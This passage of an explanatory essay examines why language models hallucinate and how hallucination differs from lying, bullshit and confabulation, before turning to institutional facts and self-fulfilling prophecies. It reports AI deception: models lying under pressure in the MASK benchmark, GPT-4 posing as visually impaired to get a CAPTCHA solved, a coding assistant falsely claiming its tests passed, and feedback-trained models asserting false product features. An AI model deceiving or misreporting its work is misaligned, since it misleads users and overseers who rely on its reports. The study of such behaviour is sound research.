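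An earlier version of the result, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, did not include questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it also lacked an independent notion of truth. A "fact" was anything the source of the training documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate by producing any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version lets the researcher decide which statements count as errors.

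### Tests that reward guessing

A pretrained model that says "I don't know" about everyone like Otto would avoid these errors, but its $\delta$ would be large. Post-training could produce such a model, since it doesn't have to preserve calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often doesn't produce one because of how developers score models.

Two hypothetical models take a test of 100 questions. Each can answer 60 correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing the right answer to each of the other 40. The first model guesses on those 40 and on average gets 64 right and 36 wrong overall. The second declines to answer them. If only right answers count, the first model scores higher on average, 64 to 60. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, though its scale might still rank "I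 don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose a penalty for wrong answers, with the rule written into the question. The instructions would name a confidence target $t$, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points, while "I don't know" would score zero. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

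which is positive exactly when $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.) A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2. On the test of 100 questions, the guesser's score falls to $64 - 3\times 36 = -44$, while the model that declined keeps its 60 points.

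Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Researchers had also tried them in specialized hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want them in the main tests that developers already compete on, because one more hallucination test would have little effect while dozens of others reward guessing. They also want each test to state how confident a model should be before answering, because that threshold depends on the penalty and no single policy is best for every penalty.

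The same researchers restated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026). They compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini declines far more often and makes many fewer errors, but o4-mini still has slightly higher accuracy. If each error lost one point, o4-mini would score below zero, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know".

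The scoring argument is convincing as arithmetic but less secure as an explanation of how chatbots behave. Kalai and colleagues concede in OpenAI's own summary that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. A leaderboard affects a model only through what the developer decides to train for, and developers can decide otherwise. Google, for example, reported that it trained its Gemma 2 models on examples of refusing to answer, in order to reduce hallucinations. Santosh Vempala, one of the researchers, described the work in a talk as "entirely theoretical", and the 2025 paper doesn't test whether changing the scoring would lead developers to produce models that guess less. The experiment by Kim and colleagues offers some indirect support. A plain instruction to admit uncertainty removed most of the confabulations in two small models, which suggests that much of their confident guessing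 was a default that prompting could change.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a much stronger claim, that no developer can eliminate hallucination. Its proof assumes that every question $s$ has exactly one correct output, $f(s)$. A model hallucinates with respect to $f$ if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from $f(s)$ for at least one question.

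The proof uses a technique called diagonalisation. It puts all the models, at all stages of training, in one numbered list and all possible questions in another. It then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's output, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's output, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. A slightly more elaborate definition makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

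The models fail here because the proof defines the correct answers to differ from theirs. If the first question is "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and the first model answers "Au", then the correct answer in this formal world is something else. The theorem establishes that for any model there is some computable function it gets wrong, but not that this function describes chemistry or anything else a user would ask about.

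Xu and colleagues do offer more realistic cases, which depend on computing time. One is to list every string of length $n$ made from two letters. For $n = 50$ there are more than a quadrillion strings, too many for any current model to print. This is a real limit, but a chatbot wouldn't mislead anyone by replying that the list was too long.

A model can also be wrong about infinitely many questions but only a vanishingly small share of all questions, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but very few among the first billion numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this argument, accepting the proofs but disputing their practical importance.

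Kalai and colleagues reply more directly, with a program that can't hallucinate. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the symbol for gold, and a calculator to do sums such as 3 + 8. It answers "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues' definition, read literally, counts even that reply as a hallucination, because it isn't the one correct output. But Xu and colleagues grant in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they exempt models with access to outside knowledge from their most general theorem. Their remaining claim is that a model which answers at least some questions beyond its training examples, without outside help, will be wrong in some conceivable world. This is much weaker than Cossio's conclusion that hallucination is an innate limitation and developers should aim to manage it rather than eliminate it.

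The database program would make a poor chatbot, though. A useful model has to answer a wide range of questions and still decline when it lacks the fact, so it must have some internal mechanism for distinguishing the two cases.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

There is evidence that models carry such a signal. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it in Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

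A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break such a list into a few components from a large dictionary. They searched for components that were active on known names and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse, across all four subjects. One component was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active on "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and on "20 Angry Men".

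To test whether these components affect the answer, Ferrando and colleagues changed the components' strength while the model was running. Turning up the "unknown" component made the smallest Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and could also make it decline questions about a famous player. After they removed that component from the model's weights, the model declined far less often. Turning up the "known" component only slightly changed the number of refusals, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it would otherwise have declined to describe.

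The researchers had found the components in the base model, before any post-training for chat, so the base model already distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Post-training seems to use that distinction. (Whether a falsehood produced while such a signal is active counts as a lie depends on what lying requires.) The interventions were strong, about twice the size of the model's normal internal activity. Their effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

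Anthropic researchers found signs of something similar in their company's commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps behind individual answers. They report that the model declines questions about people by default, but features that respond to known names switch this default off. "Michael Jordan" activates these features, so the model answers.

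This arrangement fails when the model recognises the name but lacks the fact. The name of Andrej Karpathy, whose small networks produced the fake Wikipedia citation, is familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the information requested, so it makes something up. Kalai's dissertation may be a similar case. His name is on many papers, so a model could recognise it without having learned the title of his thesis. This is a guess, because Kalai and colleagues didn't examine the chatbots' internal activity, but it would fit Niimi's results, where the model often produced a real title with the wrong details.

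Anthropic's findings come from selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method works on a simplified copy of the model that leaves some of the computation unexplained. They check the explanations by intervening in the original model, but present them only as proof that a mechanism exists in certain cases, not that it causes most hallucinations.

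### How often current models guess

An error rate means little without the rate at which the model declines to answer, since a model that never answers makes no errors. Live in the Future, a website, gives figures for three models from 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a "hallucination rate" of 86%. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of all the questions. They would be consistent if the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. On that reading, GPT-5.5 answered 37% of all the questions wrongly and declined to answer about 6%.

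The site reports hallucination rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both of which are about as accurate as GPT-5.5. The table converts the rates for all three models to shares of the whole test. It also gives each model's score per 100 questions, first if a wrong answer loses 1 point and then if it loses 3.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
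|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57% | 15% | 28% | 42 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 36 | −8 |

The three models score the same on accuracy alone. With a penalty of 3, only Claude would score better than a program that always declined. The comparison is a little unfair because the models were not told about a penalty and might have declined more often if they had been.

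The figures are second-hand, and rounding may partly explain why the three models' accuracies are so similar. The site also mistakenly divides 86 by 57 to conclude that GPT-5.5 gives about one and a half wrong answers for every right one, when the ratio on the reading above is about 0.65. All three companies have released newer models since. A rate on a knowledge test also doesn't carry over to everyday use, where people ask both easier and harder questions and the chatbot can often search the web.

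## How hallucination differs from error, lying, bullshit and confabulation

Suppose a restaurant on an island has a chatbot on its website, and a guest asks about the last ferry back to the mainland. The chatbot replies, "The last ferry leaves at 19:40." In fact it leaves at 18:40. The chatbot could have arrived at this sentence in at least five ways:

- It copied an out-of-date timetable from a travel site.
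- It had the right information (a first ferry at 6:40 and thirteen sailings an hour apart) but added thirteen hours instead of twelve.
- It had no timetable and filled the gap with a plausible time.
- The guest had written "The last one's at 19:40, isn't it?", and the chatbot agreed because its training had rewarded agreeable answers.
- The restaurant had told it to sell three-course dinners. It answers 18:40 when people ask only about ferries, but it gave this guest a later time to get the booking.

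The sentence is an error in all five cases. It is also a hallucination in the broad sense, since it is false and shows no sign of doubt. Bang and colleagues would exempt the copied timetable, because the answer agrees with the text the model received. Unlike "error" and "hallucination", the words "lie", "bullshit" and "confabulation" describe the speaker's state of mind as well as the sentence, which makes them harder to apply to a program.

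### If a waiter had said it

These words are easier to define for a waiter, because waiters clearly have beliefs and intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the traditional definition of lying has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone else, and intends that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. A waiter who thinks the last ferry leaves at 18:40, but tells a customer 19:40 to sell a dessert, has lied even if the ferry company moved the departure to 19:40 that morning.

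*Lying and Deception* reports that some philosophers don't think lying requires an intention to deceive. On their view, a boy who breaks a window and then denies it to people who saw him do it is lying, even though he can't hope to convince them.

Deception means causing or trying to cause a false belief in someone, either as a goal in itself or as a means to another goal. It doesn't require a false statement. The waiter could truthfully answer that the ferries run every hour and let the guest assume that they run all evening. He could also deceive the guest by keeping quiet when the guest mentions the wrong time. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry doesn't count such omissions as lies, because a lie needs an utterance.

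The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of what he believes is true in order to avoid saying it, but a bullshitter doesn't, and what he says may turn out to be true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as writing that what the bullshitter "does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise". A waiter who says 19:40 because it sounds right and he wants to seem like a local is pretending to inform the guest.

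Confabulation is a false account that fills a gap in knowledge with no intent to deceive. A waiter with a damaged memory might sincerely "remember" a 19:40 ferry. (Kim and colleagues' narrower sense, an error that survives every rewording, is a different matter.)

| How the waiter came to say it | Lie | Bullshit | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| He read an old timetable | no | no | no |
| He added up wrongly | no | no | no |
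| He didn't know | no | if he didn't care whether it was right | if he took it for a memory |
| He agreed with the guest | if he believed it was false | if he never considered whether it was true | no |
| He wanted to sell dinner | yes | no | no |

The old timetable and the bad sum lead to honest mistakes. We can't classify two of the other cases without knowing more about the waiter, and it isn't clear what the equivalent facts about a chatbot would be.

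### Whether a chatbot makes statements

Lying requires a statement, and several theories of language imply that chatbots don't make any. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) describes three kinds of argument for this view. One is that words refer to things through a chain of earlier uses leading back to them, and a chatbot may not be connected to that chain in the right way. Another is that an utterance has meaning only if the speaker intends to communicate something. The third concerns convention. Following a convention requires the ability to do otherwise, and the philosopher Bernard Williams held that only someone who could choose to speak insincerely can make a sincere assertion.

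If any of these arguments is right, the restaurant's chatbot can neither lie nor make an honest mistake about the ferry. But people learn things from chatbots, such as the capital of Burkina Faso. Mallory explains this as make-believe. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites the listener to imagine Italy as a boot, and the listener learns where Crotone really is. In the same way, the guest treats the chatbot as a character who knows about ferries, without necessarily believing that anyone is there.

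This account explains how something that isn't speaking can mislead a guest, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. Mallory also limits it to the chatbots of the time and allows that later systems might have intentions. Williams's condition is useful here because researchers can test part of it by checking whether a system produces one sentence when it has no reason to mislead and a contrary one when it does.

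### Belief as a consistent answer

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to mislead, provided its answers to related questions are consistent with it. A lie is a statement that differs from this belief and is intended to be accepted as true. They call a model inaccurate if its beliefs are false, and dishonest if it contradicts its beliefs, true or false.

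The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%. A human writer supplied a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the fact is yes-or-no. A second language model identifies the claim in each answer, and a program compares the results. An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts neutral answers that agree with each other. If the model evades the question, or its neutral answers conflict, the example doesn't count as a lie.

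*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. In one, private instructions give the model the facts but encourage it to tell the user something else, much as the restaurant does. Four others ask the model to stand by an earlier falsehood, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, invent statistics, or write disinformation. The last puts the model in a situation where a widely documented fact is inconvenient.

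The method separates most of the five ferry cases. The chatbot selling dinners answers 18:40 when asked neutrally, so its 19:40 is a lie. The one relying on the old timetable answers 19:40 every time, so it is honest but inaccurate. The one with no timetable may give a different time at each attempt, and if so it has no belief to contradict. A chatbot that agrees with a guest's 19:40 but otherwise answers 18:40 would count as lying, though this is more often called flattery. The chatbot that gets the sum wrong could count as having a false belief or none, depending on whether it repeats the mistake.

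Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten for which they list rates, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. The remaining cases were lies, evasions, or cases in which the model had no consistent belief. These models date from early 2025 or before, and the prompts were written to provoke lies, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a current chatbot lies in ordinary use.

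More accurate models are not necessarily more honest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (a correlation of −0.60). Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by about 12% and 9%.

### A goal in place of an intention

MASK measures contradiction much better than it measures intent. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they build the intent to mislead into the scenarios and don't check for it separately. This matters most when a user asks for disinformation. A model that writes a false press release for someone who ordered one hasn't tried to deceive that person, so it doesn't clearly meet the traditional definition of lying. Its role is closer to that of a ghostwriter, whom we might also condemn, though the client is better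 described as the liar.

As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers after removing the pressure. Its reports of having lied matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. They take this as evidence that the benchmark detects real lies. However, a model that returned to its neutral answer would also reject the false one, whether or not it had intended to deceive.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest substituting "effective intent", the outcomes that a system prioritises, for intent. For the restaurant's chatbot, one could remove the instruction to sell dinners and ask again. If the answer changes from 19:40 to 18:40, the goal of selling dinners explains the falsehood. This would support the prediction that the chatbot, like the waiter, will misstate the time whenever the truth would lose a booking, but it wouldn't prove that the chatbot has an intention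 like the waiter's.

One well-known case has most of the features of a lie. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, which Ren and colleagues cite, describes how the model tried to get a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The model pretended to be visually impaired, directing a false statement at the person it would mislead, and the statement served the goal of getting the puzzle solved.

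False reports of completed actions are harder to classify. Suppose a coding assistant reports that it ran the tests and they all passed, but the log shows that it ran none. The log doesn't show why the report was false. Reports of finished work usually include a claim that the tests passed, so the model may have filled a gap with a likely continuation, as it might when giving a ferry time. If it correctly reports under neutral questioning that it ran no tests, but claims success whenever the user would otherwise reject the work, "lie" is the better description.

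### The argument that ChatGPT bullshits

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's falsehoods are neither lies nor hallucinations. They call them bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To produce statements with indifference to their truth is to bullshit, even when the statements are true.
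2. Developers design a language model to produce convincing, humanlike text, and not to represent the world accurately.
3. Either the model has no intentions, in which case it doesn't intend to tell the truth, or its intention is to produce convincing text, which isn't an intention to tell the truth either.
4. The model is therefore indifferent to the truth, and its output is bullshit.

By this reasoning, the correct answer, "18:40", would also have been bullshit, since the chatbot would have produced it in the same way. The three philosophers accept this, writing in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things".

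In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. A student who hasn't done the reading but writes as if he had is producing hard bullshit. The three philosophers are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because soft bullshit doesn't require a mind.

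The case for hard bullshit is more tentative. Developers design a chatbot to resemble someone with beliefs who is taking part in a conversation. If that function amounts to an intention, the chatbot is misleading people about what it is doing. The three philosophers concede that this depends on disputed views about minds. They add that the user may supply the intention. For example, a student who submits a generated essay wants the teacher to think an attentive person wrote it.

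One objection to the argument for soft bullshit is that a rock doesn't care about truth either. Its proponents reply that rocks don't produce text that looks like assertions. A pocket calculator is a harder case. It has no intention to tell the truth, yet it produces something like an assertion when it displays 56 for 7 × 8. Nobody calls that bullshit, because the calculator's designers made it to give correct answers. So the absence of that intention isn't enough to make output bullshit, and the argument depends mostly on its second premise, about what developers design language models to do.

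### Information about truth

That premise fits pretraining well, but it fits the finished chatbot less well. Post-training partly rewards correct answers, which trains the chatbot to do more than sound knowledgeable, and some developers also train models to decline when they lack the fact. However, graders can reward answers that only seem correct, and the usual tests reward lucky guesses.

The three philosophers also see little reason to think that a model's outputs connect to any internal representation of the world, but there is evidence against this view. Ren and colleagues cite studies in which a network trained on the board game Othello kept an internal record of the board and Llama 2 models had structured representations of places and times. In their own tests, larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often. In their work on familiar and unfamiliar names, Ferrando and colleagues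 found that changing such internal signals can change whether a model answers at all.

These findings show that a model can have information relevant to truth, but a bullshitter may have it too. The waiter could know the timetable and answer without trying to recall it. Whether an answer is bullshit depends on how far the information guides it, and that can vary with the model and the question.

*Language Without Propositions* (2026), a preprint, accepts that hallucination resembles bullshit but sees an essential difference. Frankfurt's bullshitter understands the difference between truth and falsehood and could speak truthfully if he wanted to. The preprint holds that a language model represents tokens but not propositions, the things that can be true or false, and so has no standard of truth to disregard. Like Kalai and colleagues, the preprint allows that a model trained only on true text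 could still make errors. But its claim about propositions is hard to reconcile with models that answer consistently when questions about the same fact are worded differently, unless something in the model functions much like a proposition.

### Measuring indifference

Liang and colleagues treat indifference as a matter of degree and propose a Bullshit Index to measure it. For each of a set of statements, they estimate the model's belief $p$, the probability it gives to the statement being true when they put it as a multiple-choice question. They also record its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is

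$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r_{pb}(p, y)|$$

where $r_{pb}$ is the correlation between the beliefs and the claims. Take four statements with beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that claims the first two are true and the last two false has a correlation of about 0.99, and an index near 0. A model that claims the reverse has a correlation of about −0.99, and its index is also near 0, because a consistent liar pays close attention to the truth. If it claims that only the first and the last are true, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1.

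On this measure, a model that sincerely repeats the old ferry timetable isn't bullshitting, since its claim matches its belief. But the index describes a pattern over many statements, so it can't classify a single answer. It is also undefined for a model that claims every statement is true, because a correlation needs some variation in the claims. This excludes a chatbot that always answers "yes", which seems a clear case of indifference to the truth.

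To see what training does, Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop. An assistant helps a customer who wants a particular feature, and the cheapest of three products either has it, lacks it, or has nothing recorded about it. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training based on people's ratings. In this case the training aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. For Llama 3 8B, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

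| What the assistant knew | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing recorded | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues interpret this as a loss of commitment to the truth, since the model's estimated beliefs about which products had the feature changed much less than its claims. They describe its behaviour as largely indifferent to the truth, though the last column shows that its claims still varied somewhat with the facts. False claims increased most in percentage points when nothing was recorded. When the assistant knew the feature was missing, which makes a false claim closer to lying than to bullshit, they increased more in relative terms, nearly sixfold compared with fourfold.

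The experiment shows that post-training can make a model less truthful, which weakens the reply that post-training gives models a concern for accuracy. It doesn't show that post-training usually makes models less truthful, because the models were small and the training rewarded them for pleasing a shop customer, who is happier to hear "yes" even when it's false.

Liang and colleagues also sorted answers into kinds of bullshit. Their test, BullshitEval, has 2,400 scenarios for 100 imagined AI assistants. One kind is paltering, which uses true statements to mislead. For example, an investment assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out the high risks. This is deception, but it isn't a lie or a factual hallucination, and a fact-checker who examined only the stated claims would approve it. Other kinds are empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", and unverified claims. They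 place hallucination under unverified claims.

In these tests, making models reason in writing before they answered increased empty rhetoric and paltering. A language model classified the answers and matched the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time. But the judges agreed with each other little more than chance would predict (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the finer distinctions between kinds of bullshit are unreliable.

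### Confabulation as a replacement

In ordinary English, a person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there. The Glasgow philosophers give the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating in front of him. Macbeth's eyes normally show him what is there, but this time they fail. A language model working only from its text has no perception that could fail in this way, and it produces correct and incorrect ferry times by the same token-by-token procedure. *Language Without Propositions* adds that the metaphor suggests a rare malfunction in a system that otherwise knows the truth.

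Unlike "hallucination", "confabulation" doesn't refer to perception. It also keeps two useful parts of the comparison with people, the gap in knowledge and the lack of intent to deceive. It therefore suits the chatbot with no timetable, or one that invents a reference. It fits the bad sum and the old timetable poorly, since neither involves a gap, and it would be misleading for the chatbot that is selling dinners. It is too narrow to replace every use of "hallucination".

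Hicks and colleagues object to "confabulation" even when a model is filling a gap in its knowledge. They think the word, another term from human psychology, suggests that the model is otherwise trying to convey what it knows and does something unusual when it answers wrongly. They are right that the model predicts tokens in the same way whether its answer is right or wrong, but the processing inside the network may differ. Lindsey and colleagues' examples suggest that a familiar name can switch off a model's refusal by mistake. If this happens often, some invented answers come from a particular failure that "confabulation" describes fairly well.

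### Misinformation without intent

Another approach classifies hallucinations by their effect on public knowledge. Shao (2025), in *Beyond Misinformation*, defines misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. Disinformation is the intentional kind. Shao proposes treating AI hallucination as a distinct form of misinformation, because it arises without beliefs or motives and people have little control over which falsehood is produced.

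Shao arranges inaccuracies around a ring according to how much control people have over them. People have the most control over deliberate fakes and errors caused by badly written prompts, less over distortions caused by a developer's safety rules, and the least over hallucinations. On this scheme, the restaurant's dinner instruction makes the false ferry time largely a human product, and the guest's leading question also gives people some share in it. A time invented without such prompting is the clearest hallucination.

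The published version, *New sources of inaccuracy* (2025), opens with a less clear-cut case. In February 2025, Google's AI search summary presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. As with *Encanto 2*, people wrote the falsehood and the system repeated it. Here the system also dropped the signs that it was a joke. The example suits Shao's interest in how falsehoods reach the public, but it also shows that whether a falsehood involves "little human control" depends on whether one counts the people who first wrote it.

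The stronger reason for treating hallucination as distinct is how the falsehoods arise, not the absence of intent, since Shao's definition of misinformation already includes honest human mistakes. Misinformation researchers look for an author's motives and biases, and an invented ferry time has no author of that sort. Shao also argues that remedies such as fact-checking often assume an intentional communicator. That seems doubtful for an individual claim, since a reader can refute 19:40 with the ferry company's timetable, whatever produced the claim. It's more plausible for prevention, because there is no dishonest author to warn or discredit.

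### Blame, remedy and trust

The Glasgow philosophers worry that "hallucination" makes a chatbot sound like a person with a disorder and moves blame away from its makers and users. "Lying" can do the same by making the program sound like the culprit, and so can "bullshitting", which suggests someone who ought to care about truth and doesn't. None of these words by itself shows who is responsible when the guest misses the ferry. It's more useful to ask who supplied the old timetable, who put the chatbot on the website without a current one, and who wrote the instruction to sell dinners.

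The choice of word also suggests a remedy, and the wrong word can suggest one that won't work. An up-to-date timetable would help both the chatbot that copied an old one and the chatbot that had none, though the second could also learn to decline to answer. A calculator would fix the sum. Neither tool would do much for the chatbot that agrees with its guests, which needs different rewards in training. The chatbot selling dinners already has the correct time, so the restaurant would have to change the chatbot's instructions or monitor its answers.

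Each term implies something different about when readers should be suspicious. "Bullshit" implies that they should suspect everything a chatbot produces, which is safe but ignores that a chatbot is more likely to be right about the capital of France than about the timetable of a small island ferry. "Confabulation" implies that they should suspect obscure facts, and "lying" that they should suspect answers that serve someone's interests. Asking again in a new conversation may expose an invented time, because the chatbot may invent a different one. It may also lead the dinner-selling chatbot to answer 18:40, if the guest doesn't mention food. A chatbot that relies on the old timetable will probably repeat 19:40 however often the guest asks.

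## How social categories sustain themselves

The ferry leaves at 18:40 even if everyone on the island believes it leaves at 19:40, but a slip of card works as a ferry ticket only because the company and its passengers treat it as one. Philosophers and sociologists have tried to explain how facts of this second kind come about and why they last. Their explanations differ in how much the people involved have to understand. People who use money generally know that it depends on others being willing to take it, while people who help to ruin a bank or come to fit a diagnosis generally don't know they are doing so.

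### Why a piece of paper buys groceries

The philosopher John Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, compares a twenty-dollar bill with a knife. The knife cuts because of its physical structure, but the bill can pay for things only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle calls it a brute fact that the bill is made of paper and an institutional fact that it is money. Institutional facts are the main example of acceptance-dependent facts.

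In Searle's theory, people create institutional facts by accepting rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". *Realism and Human Kinds* (Thomasson 2003) gives the example of American money, where X is any bill that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing has issued, Y is money, and C is the United States. Searle calls such rules constitutive because they create the thing they are about. By contrast, a rule to eat with the fork in the right hand only regulates eating, which people could do without the rule.

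Nobody has to accept each bill separately. Searle imagines one that drops from the printing press through a crack in the floorboards, so that no one ever has a thought about it, and it is still money. By the same reasoning, a forged bill isn't money, even if it passes through a hundred tills, because it doesn't meet the condition that people have accepted. Thomasson puts the general principle roughly as follows, where $K$ is an institutional kind such as money and $C$ is now a set of conditions:

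$$x \text{ is } K \iff \text{for some } C,\ \text{the group accepts that whatever meets } C \text{ is } K,\ \text{and } x \text{ meets } C$$

A group can therefore be wrong about whether a particular bill meets the conditions, but not about whether meeting them is enough, because the group's acceptance makes them enough. If a society switches from cowry shells to gold as its money, the shells stop being money, but it remains true that they once were.

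The group can still be badly wrong about everything else, including why the institution exists. Thomasson, following Searle, mentions people who believe God established their king, when in fact their own acceptance keeps him in power. If they knew this, they might well be less likely to keep accepting him.

Searle at first described money as a status that people attach to an object. The philosopher Barry Smith pointed out that electronic money has no such object, and Searle conceded the point. Thomasson makes a similar correction for laws and corporations. When legislators raise their hands in the right circumstances, they create a new thing instead of giving a new status to an existing one.

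A rival explanation, which Searle rejects, treats institutions as equilibria, patterns of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning while everyone else keeps to them. Driving on the right is the usual example. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala, who want to combine the two approaches, describe a simple form of property as a pair of strategies: use the land if you occupied it first, and keep off if someone else did. Searle replies that these strategies contain no rights. He adds that he drives on the right because others do, but his duty to keep a promise doesn't depend on whether other people keep theirs.

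He is persuasive about what property is, but less so about why it lasts. He points out that people go on recognising property rights under massively unjust distributions, and explains this by the sense of obligation that comes with accepting the institution. The equilibrium theorists can add a reason he omits, that a person who stops respecting property while others still respect it will probably suffer for it.

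### The rumour about the Last National Bank

The sociologist W. I. Thomas wrote that "if men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Robert Merton, 1948) starts from this sentence, known as the Thomas theorem. Merton illustrates it with an invented bank in 1932, the Last National, which is sound. One Wednesday, factory workers queue to withdraw their savings because they have heard that the bank is insolvent. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so by the end of the next day the rumour is true.

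Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false view of a situation that leads to new behaviour, which makes the view come true. He thinks this is peculiar to human affairs, since predictions about Halley's comet don't alter its orbit. He also notes that the outcome makes it hard to see the original error. If a false rumour of insolvency causes a run that closes a bank, anyone who spread it can point to the closed doors and claim to have been right from the start.

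The sociologist Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this mistake part of the definition. The depositors' belief causes the bank to fail, but they think the bank's weakness caused their belief. Biggs therefore doesn't count driving on the left in Britain as a self-fulfilling prophecy. British drivers know they keep left because everyone else does, and they switch sides in France.

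The rumour doesn't have to be very convincing. Biggs points out that a depositor loses little by withdrawing her money from a sound bank but may lose everything by leaving it in a failing one, and that waiting for better information increases the risk. She may therefore join the queue even if she thinks the rumour is probably false, and the people behind her can't see her doubts.

A run can destroy a sound bank, as in Merton's story, but this may not have been typical. Biggs reviews statistical studies of American banks before federal deposit insurance and finds clear evidence that runs forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but little evidence that runs often destroyed them. In the 1930s, including during the Chicago panic of 1932, the banks that failed were already in worse condition than those that survived. Large depositors had better information and tended to stay with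 solvent banks.

The evidence from schools is similar. In the best-known experiments, researchers picked pupils at random and told their teachers that these pupils had special promise. Under the most favourable conditions, about 63% of them went on to score above the median of the other pupils on an IQ test, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect is real but modest, and outside experiments, teachers' expectations are mostly accurate to begin with.

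Merton was also interested in how to stop such prophecies. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance, along with other banking laws, the average was 28. The other laws and the economic recovery must account for some of that drop. But insurance made the rumour harmless to depositors even if they believed it, which reassurance from Millingville couldn't have done.

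### People who change when experts describe them

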